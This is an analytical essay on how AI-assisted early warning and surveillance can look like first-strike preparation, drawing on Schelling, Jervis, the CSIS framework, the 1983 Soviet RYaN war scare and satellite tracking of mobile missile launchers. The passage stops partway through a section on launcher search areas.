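# AI-based early warning and surveillance, and the risk that they are read as preparation for a first strike

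## Why surveillance can look like preparation for a first strike

Nuclear-armed states watch one another's forces. They use satellites, radars and intelligence for early warning, which means detecting that an opponent has launched an attack or is preparing one. They also conduct intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), collecting and analyzing information about an opponent's forces, such as where its missiles are and which of its submarines have left port. Militaries increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for both, partly because their sensors produce more data than human analysts can read.

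A state needs much the same information to see an attack coming as it needs to carry one out. If it knows where an opponent's missiles are, it can notice when crews begin to ready them, but it can also destroy them. The opponent cannot be sure why the state is watching and may assume that it is preparing a first strike. Strategists worked out most of this logic decades before anyone applied machine learning to satellite images.

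### First strikes, second strikes and warning

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive. A counterforce strike targets weapons and command systems, not cities, and a first strike only makes sense as a counterforce strike.

Much of the standard reasoning comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that a state deters an attack by being able to retaliate after it has been hit. Two states that can obliterate each other may still be in great danger if whoever shoots first wins. The balance is stable only when neither can destroy the other's means of striking back. This condition, in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first, is usually called strategic stability.

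Second-strike forces survive by being protected under concrete or by hiding. Mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, hide by moving around. Missile submarines (SSBNs), which carry nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, hide in the sea. Anyone planning a first strike has to find these launchers and submarines.

Some states do not want to rely on being able to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before the warheads land. According to SIPRI's *The role of space systems in nuclear deterrence* (2023), satellites in high orbits first detect the heat of missiles while their engines burn, and radars then supply the trajectory. Russia and the United States both keep the option of launching on warning. The US option dates from the late 1970s, and declassified records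 published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that critics often attacked it because of the risk of an accidental launch.

One guard against such accidents is dual phenomenology, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack before anyone acts on it. An infrared satellite measures heat and a radar measures reflected radio waves, so a fault or an odd patch of light that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause the same false reading in the other. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, uses the rule to judge possible missile launches detected by satellites, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16, Missile EW and NC3*. As the Nautilus Institute quotes it, the command's definition of strategic warning covers any notification that hostilities may be imminent, which can arrive days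 ahead, probably from intelligence sources. Early warning in this wider sense starts before any missile has been launched, and is then hard to separate from ISR.

### The older view

For most of the nuclear age, experts thought better warning had almost no downside. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a 2020 study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives the reasons. Accurate sensors produce fewer false alarms, and early notice gives leaders more time, so they feel less pressure to use their weapons before losing them.

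The older view also rested on the sensors available at the time. Cold War warning systems consisted mainly of radars, satellites, seismometers and underwater listening stations. They worked from outside the opponent's territory and detected attacks but did not predict them, and militaries kept them largely separate from the systems used for conventional war. They offered little help to an attacker because, for example, an infrared satellite detects a missile only after launch, when it is too late to destroy it on the ground.

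Schelling had some sympathy with this view. He admired the "open skies" proposal of 1955, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would have inspected each other from the air, because it reflected the idea that a state planning no surprise attack should want its opponent to see that. But he also reasoned that as missiles grew more accurate, concrete would stop protecting retaliatory forces, and they would have to rely on mobility and concealment. An inspector who could watch them continuously would then always know where to aim. His example was a hurricane that had once immobilized a very large part of the American B-36 bomber fleet, then the country's main means of retaliation. Knowing that the bombers were grounded, and for how long, would be far more useful to an attacker than knowing that such things happen occasionally.

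### The same data for warning and for targeting

When a satellite image shows a mobile launcher leaving its garrison, a warning analyst can read it as a possible sign of attack, and a targeting officer can take the launcher's coordinates from it. Both use the same sensor, image and software. The two uses differ in how quickly people pass the coordinates on and whether a weapon is within reach, and an outside observer can't see either.

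Hersman and colleagues give the example of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude American drone intended for conventional operations. It could also track a small country's mobile nuclear missiles. Newer processing techniques similarly let satellite radar pick out moving vehicles and measure their speed and direction.

The American infrared satellites that detect missile launches also direct missile defenses. Defenses that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so a suspicious opponent can count even these warning satellites as part of the first-strike force. Strategists call this sort of overlap, in which the same sensors, weapons or bases serve both nuclear and conventional tasks, entanglement.

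### Schelling's reciprocal fear

Schelling's RAND Corporation paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) illustrates mutual suspicion with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would prefer to leave, and the householder would prefer to let him. Yet each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks *he* is about to. Small fears on each side seem certain to increase each other until somebody fires.

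Schelling wanted to know whether this can happen to rational players, and his first answer was no. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side has some probability P of attacking even when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake, and both sides know these probabilities. Now compare a state's options. If it holds back, it can expect (1 − P) − Ph, where P is the opponent's probability. If it attacks, it can expect (1 − P)h. Holding back is better as long as

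P < 1 − h.

With h at 0.5, the limit is 0.5. If both sides have a P of 0.2, both can see that peace is the better choice for each, even after considering what the other is thinking. If one of them has a P of 0.8, both attack at once. The fears have no effect until P reaches the limit, at which point war becomes certain, rather than building up step by step.

A state that learns to find its opponent's hidden forces raises h, the value of surprise, and so lowers the limit on P. In a footnote, Schelling added the probability Q that a surprise attack succeeds, which changes the condition to P < 1 − Qh. This led him to the odd but correct conclusion that a state may gain by visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's alert system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the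 other should buy him one.

The gradual spiral does appear when Schelling drops the assumption that the players decide calmly on full information, and makes them either nervous or perfectly rational but dependent on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that grows more afraid of attack will sensibly demand less evidence before it responds. This makes it more likely to attack over a seagull, which gives its opponent reason to demand less evidence too, and so on. Both end up worse off than if they had shown restraint. When the two sides are alike in this model, they would even do better with no warning systems at all, if they could enforce such a bargain. Schelling also warned that some technical improvements in warning could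 lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

### An illustration with numbers

A simpler version of the argument brings out what surveillance does. The numbers that follow are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let p be a state's belief that it is about to come under attack, L2 its loss if the opponent strikes first, and L1 its loss if it strikes first itself (some of the opponent's weapons survive and come back). If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. It then does better to strike first if

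p × L2 > L1.

If L2 is 100 and L1 is 80, the state strikes first only if p is above 0.8. Suppose surveillance then finds most of the opponent's mobile launchers. Fewer missiles would survive a first strike to retaliate, and if that lowers L1 to 30, the threshold for p drops to 0.3.

This is a special case of a rule in the same footnote, where Schelling compares the odds of an attack with the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. Here those losses are L1 and L2 − L1. The required odds have fallen from 80:20 to 30:70.

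The state's intentions have not changed, but the opponent can work out that the state would now strike on a moderate suspicion of an attack, where before it would have needed to be almost certain. The opponent's own p, its estimate of the probability that it will be attacked, therefore rises. Suppose it sends its launchers out of their garrisons for safety. The surveillance detects the movement, which looks the same as the first moves of an attack, and the state's p rises from 0.1 to 0.4. That is high enough to justify a strike under the new threshold, though it would not have been under the old one.

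The older view is right about the effect on p. A state that can see launchers parked in their garrisons has good grounds to set p close to zero, and if surveillance did nothing else, it would be stabilizing. It can become destabilizing when the same data also reduce L1. Real leaders do not reason with such exact figures, and a "loss of 30" could still mean several destroyed cities, which most governments would do a great deal to avoid. The model also leaves out any political or moral constraints on striking first. Such constraints would raise the threshold, but better targeting data would still lower it.

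### Jervis and the security dilemma

The problem is an example of a security dilemma, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines as a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Individuals can often protect themselves without threatening their neighbours, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and whatever its intentions, that navy threatened every state that had a coast, colonies or trade of its own.

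Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defense and when others cannot tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may find compatible policies |
| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

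Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "defensive" and "offensive". Missiles aimed at cities count as defensive because a state can credibly threaten to use them only in retaliation, while anything that threatens the other side's missiles counts as offensive.

Jervis classed warning systems as defensive, along with fortifications and Russia's non-standard railway gauge, because they do not make a first strike easier. He viewed research on detecting submarines very differently, because locating them is the hardest part of any attempt to escape retaliation. A state content with the existing order could therefore show its good faith by giving up that research. But he recognized that a state also has to study detection to learn whether its own submarines are safe, and that it needs to find enemy attack submarines in a conventional war. Schelling had also thought that the United States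 had to search for ways of detecting submarines while hoping that no such methods existed.

By Jervis's test, a system that gives warning by locating an opponent's launchers is no longer clearly defensive in the way fortifications are. It makes offensive and defensive postures harder to tell apart, and if it works well it also gives the attacker an advantage, which moves the world toward the top left of the table. Jervis thought the 1950s had come close to that corner because both sides had vulnerable bombers and missiles, and that the decade would have been even more dangerous if leaders had understood their situation. Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, so an opponent that wrongly believes its launchers are exposed may behave just like one whose launchers really are.

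### The CSIS framework

Hersman and colleagues applied this reasoning to 28 technologies, from underwater drones to cyber tools. They grouped these under "strategic situational awareness", which includes both early warning and ISR, and used eight risk factors to describe how a capability might push a crisis toward escalation.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | A state can anticipate an opponent's actions | AI tools that detect anomalies in patterns of behavior |
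| Preemptive | A state can act before the opponent completes a move | Sensors that detect mobile missiles moving before launch |
| Action-enabling | New military options open up | Drones that supply targets in real time |
| Intrusive | The capability must enter territory, airspace or networks | An autonomous drone in the opponent's waters |
| Destructive | Collecting the information can damage the opponent's systems | A cyber tool that can read a command message and also alter it |
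| Clandestine | The advantage depends on secrecy, and exposure is costly | Hidden sensors on the opponent's soil |
| Vulnerable | The opponent can deny its use | A surveillance aircraft within range of air defenses |
| Dual-use | The capability serves nuclear and conventional missions | Satellites that support both |

A drone over an opponent's territory combines these factors. It is intrusive, so the opponent may see it as preparation for an attack. It is also vulnerable, so the opponent may shoot it down. If it survives, it may bring back information that makes a strike look attractive to the side that sent it.

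From here Hersman and colleagues trace three pathways to escalation. Provocation is the one closest to Schelling and Jervis. It occurs when the state under surveillance sees the collection of information as offensive, or when the information gives the watching state a reason to move first. They describe five ways in which this could come about:

1. A sensor crosses a border, and the other state treats the intrusion as an act of war, whatever its purpose.
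2. The other state misreads the mission and takes general surveillance for support of a strike.
3. Surveillance comes close to vital strategic forces, by design or by accident, and provokes a response.
4. The other state discovers a secret operation, such as a cyber intrusion, and cannot tell how much damage it has done.
5. Surveillance that began for defensive reasons reveals a chance to strike first, and the watching state takes it. Or the other state assumes that it will, and escalates before it can.

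North Korea is the main example. If its leaders believed that the United States could track and destroy their mobile missiles, they might treat any American surveillance aircraft in their airspace as a threat to those missiles, whatever its task, and prepare to use them early.

The entanglement pathway starts when a country cannot tell whether an action has a nuclear or a conventional purpose. An underwater drone may be following ordinary attack submarines that share a base with missile submarines, but the owner of the base cannot know which submarines it is tracking. The country doing the surveillance can also misread its opponent. Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites served only to detect nuclear missile launches. Their successors also support conventional operations, so an enemy in a conventional war would have ordinary military reasons to attack them, and Washington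 might mistake the attack for an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike.

The last pathway is information complexity. Too much data can leave the people who receive it unable to decide in time, or make them fall back on what they already believed. In one experiment the study cites, which used simulated command tasks, a larger amount of relevant information did not improve performance, and participants reported understanding the situation less well and trusting their teammates less. Beliefs about technology also bias how people judge warnings. Because they cannot follow how a machine arrived at its warnings, skeptics reject good ones and enthusiasts accept bad ones.

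The framework sorts possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Hersman and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance can calm a crisis by confirming that an opponent is keeping its promises. They expect transparency to remain stabilizing between great powers with secure second-strike forces. They see most of the danger between unequal opponents, where one side's arsenal is small enough that a disarming strike looks possible.

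### What AI adds

AI's most obvious contribution is speed. A mobile launcher's position goes out of date as soon as the vehicle drives off. If analysts need a day to find the launcher in a satellite image, the image is useful for little more than counting an opponent's forces, but if software finds it within minutes, a missile might still hit it. Faster analysis can therefore make images from existing satellites useful for targeting.

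AI also helps with data fusion, which combines the output of several sensors into one assessment. A blurred radar return, a brief radio signal and a gap in a garrison's usual traffic may mean little until they are combined. But fusion can weaken dual phenomenology, which depends on sensors that confirm an attack independently. If one model combines all the data into a single assessment, leaders may no longer have two to compare. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* raises this concern about Chinese interest in sensor fusion.

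Software can also learn what an opponent's bases normally look like and flag changes, in the hope of predicting a launch. Hersman and colleagues treat such prediction as the typical risk of AI, because a forecast of attack may push leaders to act while they still can, even without any targeting data. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 paper for SIPRI on military AI and nuclear escalation, doubt that such forecasts deserve much trust. AI is good at predicting outcomes governed by physics, such as where a missile will land, but bad at inferring intentions from actions. No state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear-armed state, so a model also has no examples of the preparations to learn from.

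Some researchers expect AI to make nuclear crises safer by detecting threats more reliably and reducing misreadings of an opponent's moves. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) reviews these arguments and replies that they assume transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rival nuclear powers seldom have. She worries about inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not foresee that the other will find the act escalatory. This can happen even when every system works as designed. Her article is a conceptual study of Russian doctrine and offers no evidence on how Russia actually uses AI in nuclear decisions. Her reply is persuasive where safety depends on trust between governments, but less persuasive for a state that uses AI to reject its own false alarms, since that requires no other state's cooperation.

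A disarming strike also faces physical limits. It would have to destroy launchers as well as find them, and deal with submarines, silos and scattered airbases more or less at once. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. But the owners of those arsenals can only count an opponent's satellites and drones, not test the software that reads the images, so a cautious planner will probably assume that it works.

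## The Soviet RYaN program and the war scare of 1983

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov told a conference of KGB officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. Andropov headed the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, and became leader of the Soviet Union eighteen months later. His officers, who had always reported on American political intentions, now also had to look for military preparations for a surprise attack, as their top priority. The effort was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

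*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, provides much of the public evidence on RYaN's early years. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out. One important source was Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British and defected in 1985.

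### Why Moscow wanted earlier warning

Soviet nuclear forces were large but easy to catch unprepared. None of the bombers was ready for immediate take-off, and only 15 to 18 percent of the missile submarines were normally at sea. The Board thought Moscow probably worried about the submarines at sea too, because a spy ring in the US Navy had revealed how well the Americans could track them. American simulations suggested that Soviet forces that survived a surprise attack could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that Soviet war aims required.

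Warning times were also short. By 1983, new radars and satellites had increased Soviet warning of an attack by American land-based missiles to about 30 minutes. But NATO was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Soviets calculated that these would give Moscow about 8 minutes' warning. Sources in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, put the missile's range at 2,500 km, but its actual range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

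Preparations for an attack might be detectable long before the missiles were. The KGB assumed that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the strike itself. An officer who noticed the decision or its side effects could give Moscow far more warning than any radar.

### The indicators

KGB stations in the United States received formal instructions in 1982, and those in Western Europe got a shorter version within a month. A later KGB catalogue of warning signs, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), is preserved in the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, summarizes its sections on intelligence, civil defense and the economy.

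| Area | Examples of signs |
|---|---|
| Political | Unusually many official cars parked at the White House; former presidents arriving in Washington; officials all leaving receptions or balls early |
| Military | Nuclear weapons leaving storage; missile submarines leaving port in a rush; bans on leave; units held at high readiness under the pretext of an exercise |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering Warsaw Pact countries; embassies destroying documents in bulk |
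| Civil defense | Major blood drives; spot checks on fallout shelters; museums closing to evacuate their collections |
| Economic | Large transfers of assets to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

Some of these signs, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from storage, would be alarming in any country. Others are routine events in a capital city, and a few are opposites of each other. The signs include most members of the National Security Council being in Washington at the same time, but also the president suddenly leaving. They include both extensive exercises by the strategic forces and the cancellation of scheduled exercises at missile training sites. Any one of these might happen before a real attack, but when all of them count as signs, an observer can record little as normal.

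### The computer model

The Board also describes a computer model that the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and began to use in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the balance between the superpowers had become too complicated to assess without one. The model held 40,000 weighted elements, covering military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force and currency reserves.

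The model turned all this into a single score. In effect, it calculated

S = 100 × (Soviet strength ÷ American strength).

The specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at a score of 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. They considered 40 a critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. A partly blacked-out passage mentions a Soviet preemptive attack within weeks of the score dropping below 40, but the Board found no link between the model and any operational plan. The Board could not tell how much the monthly reports influenced the Politburo.

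This score measured strength but not American intentions. The analysts linked it to war by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might attack. A stagnating Soviet economy would therefore make an American attack look more likely, even if nothing had changed in the United States.

Miles describes RYaN very differently, as a research project on the use of computers in intelligence work. The KGB housed it in a research institute. In 1983 the KGB's allies were still arguing about which indicators to include, and they settled on a final list of 292 only in 1986. About a month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made.

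The two accounts may describe different products. The Board's model compared national strength, while the system in the East German files was meant to recognize preparations for an attack. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by agency historian Benjamin Fischer, also mentions a program that the KGB was using in early 1981 and that was already several years old. If the products were different, the KGB could have had a working strength score in 1983 while its indicator system was still unfinished. Miles's evidence would then be strong evidence against the claim that a computer raised the alarm during Able Archer, but weaker evidence against the claim that the score added to a longer-term sense of decline.

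### How the reports confirmed the premise

RYaN's human reporting could mislead its users even without a finished computer system. The Board shows how this happened at the KGB's London station.

In its instructions for RYaN, KGB headquarters told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and asked them to find the evidence. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed that a surprise attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But the officers still sent alarming material because Moscow wanted it.

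The officers reported a story about a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list, and in March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. That same month, the station sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England, using information from a British newspaper. A junior officer then sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report.

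KGB field reports usually left out their specific sources, and the RYaN reports also gave little context. Readers in Moscow could not tell when an item came from a newspaper, or when the officer who sent it thought the exercise was foolish. They saw a growing file of events that matched the list. This made them more anxious, so they asked for more reports, which also matched the list.

Nothing in this process counted as evidence of peaceful intent. The catalogue has no entry, for example, for a president who stays on vacation. An empty report showed only that an officer had seen no signs, which a suspicious reader could attribute to good concealment. A blood drive is informative only if blood drives are more common before an attack than at other times, and with hundreds of indicators, some will appear in any ordinary fortnight. Some entries partly address this by specifying activity greater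 than usual, which assumes that someone knows what is usual.

The best examples come from one station and date from several months after Able Archer. They show how RYaN could mislead Moscow, but not that it did so in November 1983. The loop also worked imperfectly, since the London station often failed to send its compulsory reports and had to be reminded. In early 1985, a visitor from London tried to discuss RYaN with a senior friend at headquarters, who replied with a strong expletive.

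### What the West was doing

The Soviet Union had much hostile activity to interpret. The United States was developing accurate new missiles that could destroy Soviet silos, and in March 1983 President Reagan announced a missile defense program. According to Miles, Warsaw Pact leaders feared that the new missiles would destroy most of the Soviet nuclear force and that the defenses would then intercept what was left.

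American forces also flew reconnaissance missions and probing flights near Soviet borders. It is hard to say which Soviet measures these flights provoked. The Board heard that some American commanders exercised their forces more aggressively than others, but it did not match particular operations with Soviet reactions. In 1984 the US intelligence agencies had also admitted that they could not examine in detail how Moscow judged recent exercises and reconnaissance.

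On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had entered prohibited Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Kryuchkov told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the Soviet authorities had been absolutely convinced the aircraft was on a reconnaissance mission and would not have shot it down if they had known it was a passenger plane. The shootdown was an example of the misreading that Hersman and colleagues describe, and it made relations worse. According to press reports cited by the Board, Soviet officials concluded that Washington had engineered the incident to ensure that the Pershing missiles were deployed.

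Two months later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in which headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Its scenario began with Soviet forces crossing into West Germany and using chemical weapons, and ended with NATO nuclear strikes. NATO held such an exercise every year, and Warsaw Pact intelligence always watched it.

The 1983 version differed somewhat from earlier ones. It tested new communications for releasing nuclear weapons and took the forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several stages of alert, whereas in earlier years they had started on general alert. The Board also learned that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Chronologies published by the National Security Archive (2013) identify at least four new elements. A planner in Moscow who feared an attack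 under cover of an exercise could have seen these changes as some support for that fear, particularly since Soviet war plans assumed that NATO would attack from a large maneuver.

### The Soviet military measures

The Soviet military took some precautions long before Able Archer. In 1981 the navy ordered submarines under repair to be ready to launch within 48 hours, down from eight days. In January 1983 the armed forces added a new alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress, under which units would disperse, take shelter and prepare to launch.

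During the exercise itself, according to the Board, Soviet forces:

- moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them;
- suspended flights from 4 to 10 November, except for intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat;
- put some aircraft on 30-minute readiness around the clock and assigned them priority targets;
- flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers.

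Heavy redactions make it hard to tell how many units took part in the alerts. The best-documented alerts were in East Germany and Poland, and American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilization of the Warsaw Pact.

General Leonard Perroots, an intelligence chief with the US Air Force in Europe, noticed that Soviet air units had raised their readiness and advised against raising American readiness in return. He did not know about the fears in Moscow. The Board called his decision fortunate, if ill-informed, given the changed political environment of the time.

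Soviet preparations continued into 1984. In the spring, about 23 missile submarines took part in the largest such dispersal the United States had ever detected. For the first time since the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Politburo also decided not to lend army trucks and soldiers for the harvest.

### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

In two 1984 estimates, US intelligence agencies wrote that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda meant to discredit American policies and stir up opposition to them. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found this far too confident, given how little the agencies knew about Soviet decision-making.

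There were reasons to take the Soviet fear of a first strike seriously. Keeping submarines at high readiness and withdrawing soldiers from the harvest cost much more than propaganda. William Casey, the director of the CIA, made a similar point to Reagan in June 1984. Soviet commanders also tried to keep many of the steps they took around Able Archer secret, which would make little sense if they only wanted to influence Western voters.

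The Board also argued that analysts should have weighed both how likely each explanation was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation in 1984, ignoring a real Soviet fear of attack could have led to war. That risk is a good reason to plan military exercises cautiously, but it is not evidence that the fear was real.

The Board was more careful about Able Archer than many later accounts. It had little doubt that the exercise worried the Soviets but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". It thought some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to preempt or respond to a NATO strike, but it did not establish that the Soviet leadership had considered ordering a strike.

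Miles argues that the Soviet leadership never believed NATO was about to attack during the Able Archer 83 exercise. He relies on East German and Czechoslovak archives, records of Soviet meetings and interviews with former officials. East German planners knew the script of the exercise in advance and wrote that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers also listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release channels and believed that they would recognize a real order. If they were right, close surveillance of the other side's nuclear command helped keep them calm.

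The Politburo's meetings on 15 and 24 November dealt mostly with domestic matters. It had called an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down, so Miles reasons that it would also have met over a suspected nuclear attack. He adds that when a satellite warning system falsely reported American missiles on 26 September, the General Staff at once accepted the duty officer's judgment that the alarm was false. This suggests Soviet commanders did not readily believe every sign of attack, though they could have feared an attack and still distrusted a new warning system.

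Much of the case that war nearly broke out in November 1983 goes back to Gordievsky. He remembered an urgent telegram to KGB stations on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases, and linked it to fears of a first strike. Nobody has found the telegram in the archives, and officers then at the Soviet embassy in Washington did not recall one. Gordievsky knew what the KGB was asking its stations to report, but he was in no position to know what the General Staff believed. He later said that the exercise had not caused urgent concern.

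Miles's evidence also has gaps. The KGB archives have never been generally open to scholars, and retired officials may not want to admit that they panicked. Files from Soviet allies show what those allies knew, which was not always what Moscow thought. A small group could also have discussed the matter outside the Politburo. Andropov was seriously ill and working from bed, though his guards reported no emergency visits.

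Miles and the Board also disagree about when the Soviet alert ended. Miles dates its end to 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, and argues that frightened leaders would not have relaxed then. The Board says that flights were suspended until 10 November and that the alert was over by the 11th. If the Board is right, part of the alert continued into the phase that should have been most frightening, and Miles's argument is much weaker.

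Miles has the stronger case on whether the leadership expected an attack that week, but the broader fear is harder to dismiss. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that worries about the risk of war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. Miles also accepts that Soviet leaders feared growing American superiority and what it might later make possible. A government can consider an attack unlikely in a given week and still spend heavily on surviving one, as the Soviet Union did. A local commander can also load weapons onto aircraft as a precaution when nobody in the Kremlin expects to use them.

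### From RYaN to machine learning

*Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (Blank, 2021) draws a parallel between RYaN and AI. The title exaggerates, since nobody has shown that the Soviet model led to any military decision. But some of RYaN's problems could easily recur in a system that learns from data.

The designers of an AI warning system would still have to decide what preparations for a nuclear attack look like. With no real cases to learn from, they would have to use exercises, conventional wars or expert opinion. If the experts believe that a superior opponent will attack, the model can learn to treat superiority as a warning sign, and the probability it produces will reflect their assumption. The Board suspected that Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, found a numerical score especially credible, and modern officials may well do the same. If a high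 score leads them to point more sensors at the suspected activity, they will probably find more of it, much as Moscow did when it asked the KGB's London station for more reports.

Software could avoid some of the other problems. A program that analyzes satellite images does not depend on officers who are trying to satisfy their superiors, and it can record where each piece of evidence came from. Its developers can measure how often each sign appears in peacetime, discard uninformative ones such as blood drives, and test the program on past exercises.

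Such tests would help less with an exercise like Able Archer 83. It differed from earlier years' exercises, so a program looking for unusual activity would have been right to flag it. Working out why NATO had changed its procedures was harder, and for that the Warsaw Pact had a spy in Brussels and a copy of the exercise's script. It also had time, since the model's reports went to the Politburo once a month and skeptical officers had years to lose interest in RYaN. A system that delivers a warning within minutes gives people much less opportunity to doubt it.

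RYaN also posed little direct threat to the United States. Counting cars outside the White House could not help the Soviet Union destroy missile silos, so the danger was that Moscow might wrongly conclude that the United States was preparing to attack. A system that finds mobile launchers or submarines can lead to the same mistake, but accurate detections would also help an attacker target those weapons.

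## Finding mobile missiles and missile submarines with AI

To help destroy a mobile launcher, a surveillance system has to detect it, distinguish it from other vehicles, track it as it moves, and send its position to a weapon that can arrive before the launcher moves away. Machine learning greatly speeds up some of these steps but barely speeds up others. Missile submarines are harder to find because light and radar waves barely penetrate seawater.

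### How satellites find a launcher

The simplest sensor is a camera in orbit, but it needs daylight and a fairly clear sky. Over land it has both about 30 percent of the time, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. They checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a camera could have seen all four at once less than 1 percent of the time. An attacker who wants to see an opponent's whole force at once therefore needs radar, which works at night and through clouds.

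Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that a satellite collects as it moves along its orbit, so a small antenna can produce an image as sharp as a much larger one would. The operator can scan a wide area coarsely or keep the beam on one spot for a detailed image. Another technique, ground moving target indication (GMTI), picks out moving vehicles. Radar waves that bounce off a moving truck come back at a slightly different frequency from those that bounce off the road. The difference is hard to measure from orbit because the satellite's own speed shifts the frequency far more than the truck's does. Even so, Canadian engineers used the RADARSAT-2 satellite to detect cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h.

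When a launcher parks, it disappears from the moving-target display, and operators have to find it again with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) among everything else parked nearby. Radio signals may help, since several satellites together can triangulate a transmitter's position. Aircraft and drones get much closer than satellites, so they need less powerful radars, but they cannot fly over an opponent's territory in peacetime, and air defenses may shoot them down in a war.

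Machine learning is most useful for choosing which objects in a wide scan need a closer look. Software searches coarse images for objects that might be launchers and points a sharper sensor at each one, which analysts call cueing. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) compares the tracking of mobile targets to the phone apps of American car insurers. An insurer can use a phone's position and speed to learn a customer's habits well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The example shows how a lot of weak data can identify one vehicle. The comparison is limited, however, because drivers install the app voluntarily to get a discount, while a missile crew has strong reason not to carry phones.

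### How far a launcher can go between two looks

Suppose a satellite sees a launcher on the road, and the next satellite passes over after a time t. If the launcher can drive at speed v, it is now somewhere in a circle with the area

A = π(vt)².

A mobile launcher driving at 60 km/h can travel 30 km in a 30-minute gap between observations, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,830 square km. A 5-minute gap reduces the circle to about 79 square km. The area grows with the square of the time, so observing six times as often makes it 36 times smaller. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which further reduces the area to search. But many existing satellites pass over much less often. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat camera satellites that together pass over a given place about six times a day. In the four hours between passes, a launcher could drive 240 km.

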